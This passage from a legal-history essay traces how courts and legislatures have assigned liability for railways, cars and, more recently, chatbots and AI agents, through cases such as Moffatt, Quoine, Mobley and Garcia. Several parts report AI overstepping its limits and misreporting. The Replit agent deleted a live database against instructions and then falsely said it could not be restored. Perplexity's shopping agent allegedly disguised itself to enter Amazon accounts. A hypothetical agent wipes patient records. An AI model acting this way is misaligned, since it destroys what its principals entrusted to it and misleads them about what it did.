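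Insurance explains even less. American insurers first sold liability cover in the 1880s, after courts had formed the railway rules, and courts settled the car rule twenty years before Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory. Victims were much more likely to collect when a solvent business or its insurer could pay, and this gave lawyers a reason to bring more claims, but it does not seem to have made judges agree faster. A legislature had made the employer liable through compensation law before any robot arrived, but the claim against the maker still took 27 years.

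The third idea, that rules settle sooner when a legislature or regulator has already named the responsible person, has the best evidence. Massachusetts made railroads pay for fires in 1837 unless they proved that they had been careful, and removed that defence in 1840. By the first reported case, in 1847, the parties were arguing only about how far the fire had spread. Connecticut adopted a weaker rule in 1840, which treated the fire as evidence of negligence that the company could rebut. Companies could easily produce proof of care, and the people whose property had burned had little evidence to counter it. The state moved to strict liability 41 years later, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

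Vague wording can undo the advantage. An 1870 Kansas law made railroads liable for all damage caused by their neglect, which seemed broad enough to end the fellow-servant rule. The state's judges held that it left workers' position essentially unchanged, since it had begun as a bill to make railroads fence their lines or pay for injured livestock. Companies could also delay the effect of a clear statute by challenging it. A locomotive burned down a Missouri landowner's house and barn in August 1887, a few months after the state had made railroads strictly liable, and the company kept the case going until January 1897.

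Holding one person responsible also leaves everyone else's liability open. In the first autopilot case, two years after the collision, no one could seriously dispute that the pilot had a duty to keep watch. The New Jersey judges in *Packin* easily found that a motorist using cruise control was still driving. Federal aviation rules and state traffic codes had made both answers easy, but neither covered what the maker should pay, which is still unsettled for autopilots and driver-assist systems.

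Eight rows are too few to separate these causes properly. The rule for cars may have come quickly simply because the old law of careless coachmen fitted careless motorists well.

### Settled rules that legislatures threw out

A settled rule can still be a bad one, and courts may be the last to abandon it. Under contributory negligence, for example, anyone partly to blame for their own injury lost the whole claim. Georgia's judges moved towards reducing the damages instead in the 1850s. Illinois experimented with the idea from 1858 but formally rejected it in 1894. Ranney finds that courts hesitated partly because they feared giving juries too much power, since a Georgia judge had admitted that there was no more definite standard for dividing the blame than "the enlightened opinion of the jury". In 1910 Mississippi passed the first statute that applied the idea to every kind of accident. Forty-six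 states now reduce a careless victim's damages in many cases where the old rule would have barred the claim, and juries routinely divide blame by percentage, as the Miami jury did between McGee and Tesla.

The fellow-servant rule shows the same pattern more clearly, because legislatures began to abolish it while other states' courts were still adopting it. The Kansas court said in 1871 that anyone willing to work beside an incompetent colleague without reporting him should "bear the consequences". Three years later the legislature made railroads liable for their employees' negligence towards one another, in an Act closely modelled on Iowa's. Railroads challenged the Act in the U.S. Supreme Court and lost. In 1911 the state adopted a compensation scheme that employers could choose whether to join.

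Congress had ended the fellow-servant rule for interstate railroad workers in 1908, but in 1912 the U.S. Supreme Court answered the question about the man in the repair yard under the old common law. Justice Holmes conceded that the doctrine might be "a bad exception to a bad rule, but it is established", and held that judges could not discard it just because they thought it unwise. The two sets of employees were fellow servants, so the railroad was not liable.

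## Chatbots and AI agents: the first rulings and statutes, 1972 to 2026

Software was making costly mistakes for its owners long before chatbots existed. The early disputes were about money rather than injuries, and judges decided them by asking what the people behind the program had done. Judges and lawyers have since applied parts of that approach to chatbots and to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions and complete tasks with little step-by-step human direction.

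### The insurer's computer

At about 12:45 on the morning of Saturday 4 October 1969, Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had an accident that killed a pedestrian. His State Farm car insurance had lapsed six weeks earlier because he had not paid the premium. Later that morning he posted a cheque to State Farm's local agent, Dame, and then went to tell him about the accident. Dame collected the letter at about 1 p.m. and sent the cheque to the regional office, but mentioned neither the accident nor the time he had received the payment. Without this information, the office's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 that morning, before the accident.

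State Farm's claims staff had known the facts since the Monday, but the company still posted the reinstated policy to Bockhorst on 10 October and did not tell him until 18 November that he was not covered. The company argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse him, because an inflexible machine had produced the policy. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), Judge Murrah of the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit replied that a computer works only from the information and directions people give it, and that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

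The computer mattered less to the outcome than that remark suggests. Dame had left out the facts that would have stopped the reinstatement, and the claims staff had let five weeks pass. Murrah held that a company must answer for what some of its employees know and others do. The case would have been harder if every employee had done the job properly and the program had still gone wrong.

### The electronic agent as a tool

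By the 1990s, programs were ordering goods from one another, and lawyers wondered whether a contract could exist if no person had agreed to it. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), it could. The act is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for state legislatures to adopt. *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), by Gabriel, who helped draft the act, dates it to the summer of 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it.

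The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", meaning a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. The same definition appears in the Maine Legislature's *LD 2557*. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knew about the contract or looked at its terms.

The word "agent" is misleading here. In ordinary law an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal, with the consent of both and under the principal's control. If an agent goes beyond its instructions, the principal may not have to honour the deal. The drafters' official comments instead treat the electronic agent as a tool that "has no independent volition of its own", so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. Suppose a buyer tells a program to spend no more than $500 and it orders goods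 for $5,000. The buyer can argue that the program had no authority to place the order if it is like a human agent, but probably owes the money if it is like a tool.

The Act does protect a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. If the program gave no chance to correct the error, the person can cancel by acting promptly and returning whatever they received. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

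### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2 traded on it using software written almost entirely by a director, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own pricing program, which lost its connection to outside market prices. That program placed about 98 percent of the orders that kept the market going, so available orders soon thinned out. The exchange then calculated that two traders could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

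The best price on offer was B2C2's fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, which Boonen had programmed its software to quote when it could find no usable orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

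A contract can fail if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew. But no human knew about these trades until they were over. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange, where nobody would have agreed to such a price, and to treat the programs as their owners' legal agents. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, thought the imaginary meeting artificial, since both sides had chosen to trade by computer. He declined to define the legal relationship between a program and its owner. For his purposes the programs were machines, no different from a kitchen blender or a robot assembling a car.

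Thorley used the blender comparison to decide whose knowledge to examine. A cook puts the ingredients in a blender and starts it, so the cook's knowledge is what matters. The person who switches on trading software decides very little, so Thorley looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that the programmer's knowledge counted, but they extended the relevant period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a programmer could discover a mistake later, leave the software running and profit from the mistake. To show that programs can make contracts on their owners' behalf, the majority relied on an English case in which a court had compared insurance software to an automatic ticket machine. The machine's owner makes an offer by having it ready to take money, even if nobody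 is watching.

Quoine therefore had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and that he meant to exploit such a mistake. The judges found that he had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep the software running, and had never thought about borrowers whose positions the exchange might close. Quoine lost the contract claim but defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust.

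Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. On the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance took this to mean that B2C2 recognised the mistake as soon as a human looked. He thought a court should be able to undo trades if both sides could see the error at once, no third party had been affected and the trades were easy to undo. The Law Gazette reported his view that the law "must be adapted to the new worlds" of algorithms and AI. The majority answered that the email showed only what Boonen knew after the trades.

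The majority's rule suits traders who want to know that a deal is final, but it works less well for AI agents. The judges stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so they could work back from the result to what the programmer had intended. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same request, and no one wrote a rule for each response. Thorley expressly left the question of a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own" for later cases.

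### A chatbot on an airline's website

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date of the ticket, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

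In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Employers usually are liable for such people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether a customer read something on a fixed page or in a chat.

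Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He had almost no evidence about how the airline had built or tested it, because Air Canada had supplied none. In effect, he treated the false answer as evidence of carelessness unless the airline could explain it, much as courts had treated derailments in railway cases. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

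The case is famous but weak authority, because other courts need not follow the tribunal, an employee represented the airline, and Moffatt had no lawyer. The comparison with a website was also easier because the chatbot only gave information. If it had rebooked the flight on its own initiative, Rivers would have had to ask what it was allowed to do.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, won a defamation case in a Georgia court without a trial in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, faced accusations of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked, found that this was wrong and did not publish it, but Walters sued. The judge thought that a reader who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors would not have taken the answer as fact, and found no proof that OpenAI had been careless or that Walters had suffered any loss. Walters had no dealings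 with OpenAI and nobody had relied on the falsehood, while Moffatt was a customer who had bought two tickets because of the airline chatbot's answer.

### Software that turns down job applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

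Workday argued that it only sold software. American anti-discrimination statutes apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue on that basis. Taking Mobley's allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, she found that the employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their own job, rejecting some candidates and moving others forward.

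Lin's main comparison was with a pension administrator. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court had held a firm that ran an employer's retirement plan liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. Whether the firm calculated the payments by hand or by machine had not mattered. Lin wrote that, on Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that produced the same unequal payments.

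Lin still had to explain why her reasoning did not make every software company an agent. As the law firm Seyfarth notes, she accepted that spreadsheets and email systems are not agents, because nobody has delegated responsibility to them. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended and rejected people instead of mechanically applying criteria that the employer had chosen. Judges had long used the word "robot" for something without discretion, but in *Mobley* Lin treated Workday as more than a toolmaker because its software appeared to exercise discretion.

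The agent in this reasoning is the company, Workday, not its program, although commentators often blur the two. Mobley's claim is also unusual because it seeks to hold the agent liable for its own wrong, whereas vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its agent's. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* describes a ruling of 22 June 2026 in which Lin made explicit that Workday's liability on the California-law claims does not depend on whether its customers are also liable.

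The agency analogy is weakest on control, because an agent is supposed to act under its principal's control and employers cannot see how Workday's tools rank people. Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that control in agency law means the right to control, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer can override a rejection, switch off a feature or end the contract. Lin, by contrast, had reasoned that because customers did not closely supervise Workday, making them liable would not be enough to discipline it. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be guilty of intentional discrimination, and nobody would be unless the vendor counted as an agent.

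Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to be used to discriminate. The case continues on a theory of disparate impact, which covers practices that screen out a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

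More than 15,000 people had joined the case by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Workday describes itself as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge", and argues that the three disputed features came from two companies and that each customer configures them separately. So far the case has established that a software vendor can be an employer's agent, but not that these tools discriminated against anyone.

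### Chatbots and users' deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She claimed that the app was defective and that the company had been careless.

Character Technologies argued that the conversations were speech, like the song lyrics and games that parents in earlier cases had unsuccessfully blamed for their children's suicides. Courts have usually held that words and ideas are not products, partly because treating them as products would make authors and publishers strictly liable for what readers do. Garcia's lawyers compared the app to software that judges had treated as a product, such as ride-hailing and dating apps.

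In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of the case go ahead. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most chatbots). She held that the app was a product for claims based on defects in the app itself, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. She also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component.

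That line is workable for age checks but much harder to draw for the conversations. If a chatbot keeps up a romantic exchange with a child who is talking about suicide, the fault lies partly in how the company trained and designed it and partly in the words. *Holbrook*, the robot production line case, was easier because the program moved steel, which was plainly not speech. Conway's ruling was also an early one, and no appeal court reviewed it. In January 2026 the parties disclosed that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had sued in other states.

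The suits against OpenAI raise the same question. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed safety testing. They claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI answered in November that he had misused the product and broken its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. The maker in *Holbrook* also argued misuse, but the defence failed because the maker could have foreseen that workers would climb the walls. Raine's parents can similarly argue that OpenAI could have foreseen that distressed teenagers would use ChatGPT.

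Seven more suits followed in California that November, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions that she was part of a conspiracy against him. Adams had never used ChatGPT and, like the couple on Card Sound Road, cannot share the blame for how someone else used the product. But her son killed her deliberately, and courts have traditionally been more willing to find that a crime breaks the chain of causation between a maker and an injury than that a driver's inattention does.

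### The shopping agent and the locked door

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon, which had told Perplexity to stop, claimed that the agent was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser and sued under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers.

Perplexity compared the agent to a human assistant whom a customer sends to the shops, and who has the customer's permission to be there. Amazon compared it to a burglar, arguing that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful. Amazon also pointed to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

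The federal appeals court for California had already considered a similar argument in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that kept using people's Facebook accounts with their permission after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out despite the friend's permission. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied much the same distinction to the shopping agent. She found strong evidence that it entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. The appeals court put her order on hold later that month.

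This dispute is about access, but the helper comparison could hurt Perplexity if a purchase goes wrong, because a company that has called its product the customer's assistant to get into a shop will find it harder to call it a mere tool after it buys the wrong thing.

### Which losses lead to which analogy

| Case | Loss | Comparison the defendant wanted | Comparison the court accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
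| *Bockhorst*, 1972 | Money | An inflexible machine that nobody at the company directed | Human error by the company's staff |
| *Quoine*, 2020 | Money | Traders meeting face to face | A factory robot or a ticket machine |
| *Moffatt*, 2024 | Money | In effect, a separate legal entity | A page on the airline's website |
| *Mobley*, 2024 onward | Lost jobs | Ordinary office software | An outside firm doing the employer's hiring |
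| *Garcia*, 2025 | Death | A song or a game | A product, as far as the app's design goes |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity*, 2026 | Control of its website | The customer's helper | A visitor whom the owner has barred |

The product comparison has appeared in cases where someone died, and the other comparisons in cases where someone lost money, an opportunity or control of a computer. Existing law largely explains this difference. Someone who suffers only financial loss usually cannot sue a careless stranger in tort, and product liability normally covers injury and damage to property other than the product. People who have lost money therefore rely on a contract, a false statement made to them as customers, or a statute. Someone with a bodily injury can sue without any prior relationship with the defendant.

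None of the claims in the table concerns an agent that injured a stranger while carrying out a task. A well-known accident in July 2025 harmed the agent's own user. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent made by the company Replit, and had told it to change nothing without permission. It deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised a refund. No judge had to decide what the rule was, as with the landowners whose woods burned beside the early railways.

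### Statutes that close off a defence

Utah and California have passed early laws against one narrow defence, blaming the AI itself. Under a Utah law of 2024, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules cannot defend itself by blaming generative AI for the statement or act. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

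The Californian law creates no new claim. An injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The law would have ruled out the argument that Rivers found in Air Canada's defence, but it does not resolve the problem in *Quoine* of finding a human who had the relevant knowledge.

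Another California law in force since January 2026 covers companion chatbots such as Character.AI. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. As with the statutory fire rules for railways, the legislature rather than a jury has decided part of what care requires.

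### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union has settled by statute the question Conway had to approach by analogy. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

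The maker is liable without proof of carelessness if the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and a maker that still controls the software through updates can be liable for defects that arise later. Three provisions on proof could matter as much as the definition:

- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
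- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. This is close to the inference that Byrne won for his barrel of flour.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The last provision addresses the problem in the case of Helen Payne, who lost because she could not show why a factory robot had moved. Makers keep one important defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence resembles the rule in *Readhead* on invisible flaws in railway wheels, and member states can exclude it.

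The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of data that the owner did not use for work. It therefore covers losses like Garcia's, but not those of Moffatt or Mobley, who suffered neither injury nor damage to property, or Lemkin, whose database was for business. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

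### Bills in Congress and the American Law Institute

Bills in the US Congress have taken opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow people to sue developers in federal court for defective design and inadequate warnings. This would write the product analogy from *Garcia* into federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system to serve a client, provided that they publish certain information about it. The client would sue the professional instead. The bill extends the learned-intermediary idea from medical devices and goes beyond it, since the maker of a surgical robot can still be liable for a defective design.

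The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models do something unintended to third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If victims did not have to prove carelessness, the rule would be close to the one for keepers of wild animals.

The American Law Institute, whose section 402A spread strict product liability through the states, began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, the month Garcia sued. Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, leads the drafting. The Institute chose to write Principles, which can recommend rules to courts in new areas with little established law, rather than another Restatement. No American appeals court had decided whether a chatbot is a product when Geistfeld started, whereas Prosser could build on *Greenman* and half a century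 of decisions since *MacPherson* when he drafted section 402A.

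## What the record predicts for AI agents

The first rulings on AI mostly concern fares, job applications and conversations, so they give little guidance on an agent that injures a stranger while carrying out a task. Scholars have instead looked for patterns in how courts dealt with earlier machines. Some also made forecasts about driverless cars, and enough has happened since to check those forecasts.

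### Patterns in the older cases

Kyle Graham, a law professor, studied how courts first applied tort law to cars, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. In 2012 Graham described five recurring themes, and coaches and railways supply further examples:

- The first cases may be unusual, yet their rules last. *Winterbottom* concerned a broken promise to repair a coach, but manufacturers were still relying on it decades later.
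- Early analogies often rest on a likeness of form and wear badly. American courts eventually gave up comparing a railway turntable to a baited trap.
- It is hard to separate a new machine's unreasonable risks from its benefits. The Kansas City judge made allowances for cable cars because engineers were still experimenting with them.
- Early users have more trouble than later ones in identifying a claim and winning it. New York judges thought that railway travellers knowingly accepted some risk.
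- Doubt about whether a claim exists keeps people from suing for a long time. Landowners beside the first railways took private payments for burned haystacks years before any court ruled on sparks.

If these themes hold for agents, courts will keep following the early rulings even in cases without the unusual facts behind them, and the small number of suits so far is poor evidence of how much harm agents have done. But the themes do not help predict which analogy courts will choose.

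Gifford tries to predict the liability rule itself from four factors: how often a technology injures people, how badly, how hard it is for victims to prove their claims, and how useful it seems. In his model, these factors determine whether the technology falls under negligence, strict liability in the courts, or a no-fault scheme, which pays limited sums regardless of who was careless.

| Combination | Rule it favours | Gifford's example |
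|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries, and a business that judges think very useful | Negligence | Railways |
| Frequent injuries, fault hard to prove, and employers afraid of large jury awards | No-fault scheme | Factories |
| Very frequent claims, mostly modest, each costly to prove | No-fault scheme, or insurers' formulas that work like one | Cars |
| Larger claims, with fault very hard to prove | Strict liability | Manufacturing defects |
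| Growing liability that seems to threaten useful products | A return towards negligence | Design and warning defects since the 1980s |

Defendants' total bill is the number of successful claims multiplied by their average size. A rising bill creates pressure both to expand liability and to limit it, because more injured people want payment and more businesses want protection. The model's outcome therefore depends mostly on difficulty of proof and usefulness. Gifford accepts that weighing the factors is a political choice, so the model explains a change afterwards better than it predicts one.

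Gifford expected driverless cars to reduce accidents by perhaps 90 percent, but expected the remaining ones to be worse because the cars would travel faster and closer together. Even if the average injury cost twice as much, the total bill would fall to a fifth. Proof would be harder because the evidence would be code and electronic signals from several vehicles, unless manufacturers installed event recorders like those on aircraft. Gifford concluded that victims should not have to prove who caused the accident. Manufacturers and road operators would instead pay collectively, through either strict liability or a no-fault scheme. Only Congress could set up the no-fault scheme effectively, and lawyers whose income depends on car accident cases would strongly oppose it.

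### How the forecasts for driverless cars have done

Elish and Hwang's forecast that driverless cars would cause no legal crisis has held up well. Prosecutors charged the people in the driver's seats under ordinary criminal law, and the Miami jury in *Benavides* applied ordinary Florida design-defect rules.

Their related worry, that the human would take the blame, came true for Uber's test driver but only partly for George McGee, because the jury put a third of the responsibility on Tesla. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* warns that designers have an incentive to leave the driver just enough control for a court to find the driver at fault. Google blamed human drivers for all 12 accidents its test cars had up to May 2015. Ten were rear-end collisions, possibly because the cars drove in ways the people behind them did not expect.

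The analogies proposed for driverless cars have had mixed success. In *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, King argued that a horse was a better comparison than an elevator, an autopilot or a human being. Horses and driverless cars both perceive their surroundings and can act dangerously when they misread them. The horse comparison has had little visible effect, perhaps because plaintiffs usually want to sue the manufacturer and horses have no manufacturer. Several legislatures preferred the human comparison and named the driving system as the driver. The autopilot comparison described driver-assist cases fairly well until the Miami verdict. The elevator comparison suits robotaxis, but no court has yet ruled on it.

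Marchant (2020) predicted that people would sue makers of driverless cars even over collisions the car did not cause. Such a car can avoid collisions much better than a human driver, so a lawyer can nearly always argue that it should have avoided the one at issue. The claim in *Benavides* that the Tesla should have braked for a parked car is similar, although it concerned a driver-assist system. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, thought that fear of such suits did not justify a federal law displacing state injury suits.

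The torts scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin wanted a federal law. According to Ellen Bublick's review for Jotwell, their scheme would start once highly automated vehicles made up 25 percent of the fleet. Manufacturers would then pay into a fund that compensated every bodily injury arising from the vehicles' operation, without proof of a defect. Bublick objected that rain, road design or the theft of metal from a "smart" road could also contribute to an accident, so someone would have to decide when to attribute it to the vehicle.

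In his reply, *Commuting to Mars*, Calo argued that nobody knew what form the technology would take. In the 1990s the US Department of Transportation expected the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails, and it staged a much-admired demonstration in California in 1997. A liability scheme built around manufacturers' design choices would have been little use for that system. Calo also expected companies or cities to own fleets of driverless cars, whereas Abraham and Rabin assumed that private owners would insure their own cars.

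Abraham and Rabin answered in *The Future is Almost Here* that the fund could charge Google or Uber as easily as Ford. They also argued that waiting amounts to choosing product liability law, which governs until someone replaces it.

So far both sides have been partly right. Gifford reported that carmakers expected fully autonomous cars to be widely available to consumers by 2021, but driverless cars arrived mainly as company-owned taxis, largely as Calo foresaw. Product law did take over by default, and the victims on Card Sound Road waited six years for a verdict. Britain's 2018 Act, under which the insurer pays first, may be a compromise between the two positions because it works whoever owns the car.

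Other scholars think the history shows that judges need no new rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies from the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and hasty legislation. He thinks the resulting statutes protect established firms and become outdated, while general rules on harm, fraud and contract already cover the new cases. Epstein (2020), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that traffic rules had to change as cars replaced carriages, but that the basic liability rules have changed little since the stagecoach.

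This fits passengers and motorists, but not railway workers or English farmers, whose position improved only through legislation. It also does not fit product liability, which American judges remade themselves.

### An invented accident

Suppose a clinic hires a company to tidy its patient records. The company uses an AI agent that a developer built, gives it permission to delete files, and tells it to remove duplicates. The agent deletes every record and the backup. An abnormal test result is lost, so a patient's treatment starts four months late, and the patient suffers lasting harm valued at $700,000. The clinic loses another $200,000 from cancelled appointments and rebuilding its files, for a total loss of $900,000.

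Assume also that the clinic's contract limits what the company owes it to $50,000, and that the clinic kept no separate copy of its records. Because the clinic kept no copy, a jury assigns it a quarter of the responsibility for the patient's injury. Each defendant pays only its own share, as in Miami, so the clinic owes the patient $175,000 and the patient must get the other $525,000 from the company or the developer. The table shows the result under each analogy if the patient wins.

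| The agent is like | Sued with the clinic | What the patient must prove | Main defence | Company pays | Developer pays | Clinic bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Company | Its staff set up or supervised the agent carelessly | They took reasonable care | $575,000 | $0 | $325,000 |
| An employee | Company | The agent did worse than a careful worker would have | Deleting backups was outside its job | $575,000 | $0 | $325,000 |
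| A product | Developer | A defect in the design or warnings led to the deletion | The company misused it, or software is not a product | $50,000 | $525,000 | $325,000 |
| A carrier | Company | The records vanished while in its charge | It took the highest care, or the patient was not its customer | $725,000 | $0 | $175,000 |
| A wild animal | Company, as keeper | The company kept the agent and the agent did the harm | This kind of agent is not dangerous by nature | $575,000 | $0 | $325,000 |
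| Blasting, or another abnormally dangerous activity | Developer | Such agents are very dangerous however careful everyone is, and their use is uncommon | They are in common use | $50,000 | $525,000 | $325,000 |

The carrier row assumes that the court applies the old rule for goods, under which the company also owes the clinic for the lost records, and that the court refuses to enforce the $50,000 limit. In the product row, a real jury might well divide the $525,000 between the developer and the company.

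The patient collects $700,000 in every row. The analogy changes who pays and, more importantly, how likely the patient is to win. Suppose the patient has a 30 percent chance of proving that the company's staff were careless, and an 80 percent chance of proving that a careful worker would not have deleted the backup. Lawyers negotiating a settlement would then value the claim against the company at about $157,500 if courts treat the agent as a tool and $420,000 if they treat it as an employee.

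The division of blame could also matter more than the example suggests. Some states bar claims by plaintiffs who are mostly at fault, so a few extra percentage points of blame can make a victim lose the whole claim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports research with mock jurors on how people shift fault away from generative AI systems and how they respond to these "liability cliffs".

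### Tool or employee

The tool comparison has the most legal support for business dealings, since the American model law on electronic contracts and the Singapore judges in *Quoine* relied on it. For injuries, it leads to ordinary negligence. The main objection is that nobody can find the careless act, because a bad outcome might come from the training data, the developer's instructions or the way the company set the agent up. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls this entanglement of causes "unmappability".

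In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) replies that a plaintiff does not have to find the faulty line of code. He uses the suit over the Cruise car and the motorcyclist to show how a machine's detailed logs can prove fault by inference, as the fall of a barrel once did. The clinic's patient might find in the logs that the company had switched off a confirmation step. But the accident itself would be weaker evidence of fault, because nobody yet has long experience of how agents normally behave. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) points out that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so a mistake alone does not show that anyone was careless.

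Anat Lior, who writes on AI and insurance, has made the fullest case for treating AI agents like employees. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares this analogy with rivals such as products, animals, "electronic persons" and slaves. Lior prefers the employee analogy because victims would get a remedy and the industry could keep developing under a rule that courts already know. Lior still defended the approach in August 2025 on a Lawfare podcast, *The Legal Maze of AI Liability* (Frazier and Lior, 2025).

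The old railway cases support this argument. In *Derby*, a conductor's disobedience was no defence for the railway. By the same reasoning, a company could not escape liability by showing that it had told the agent to delete only duplicates. The defence that the task was outside the agent's job would also fail if that job was to tidy files.

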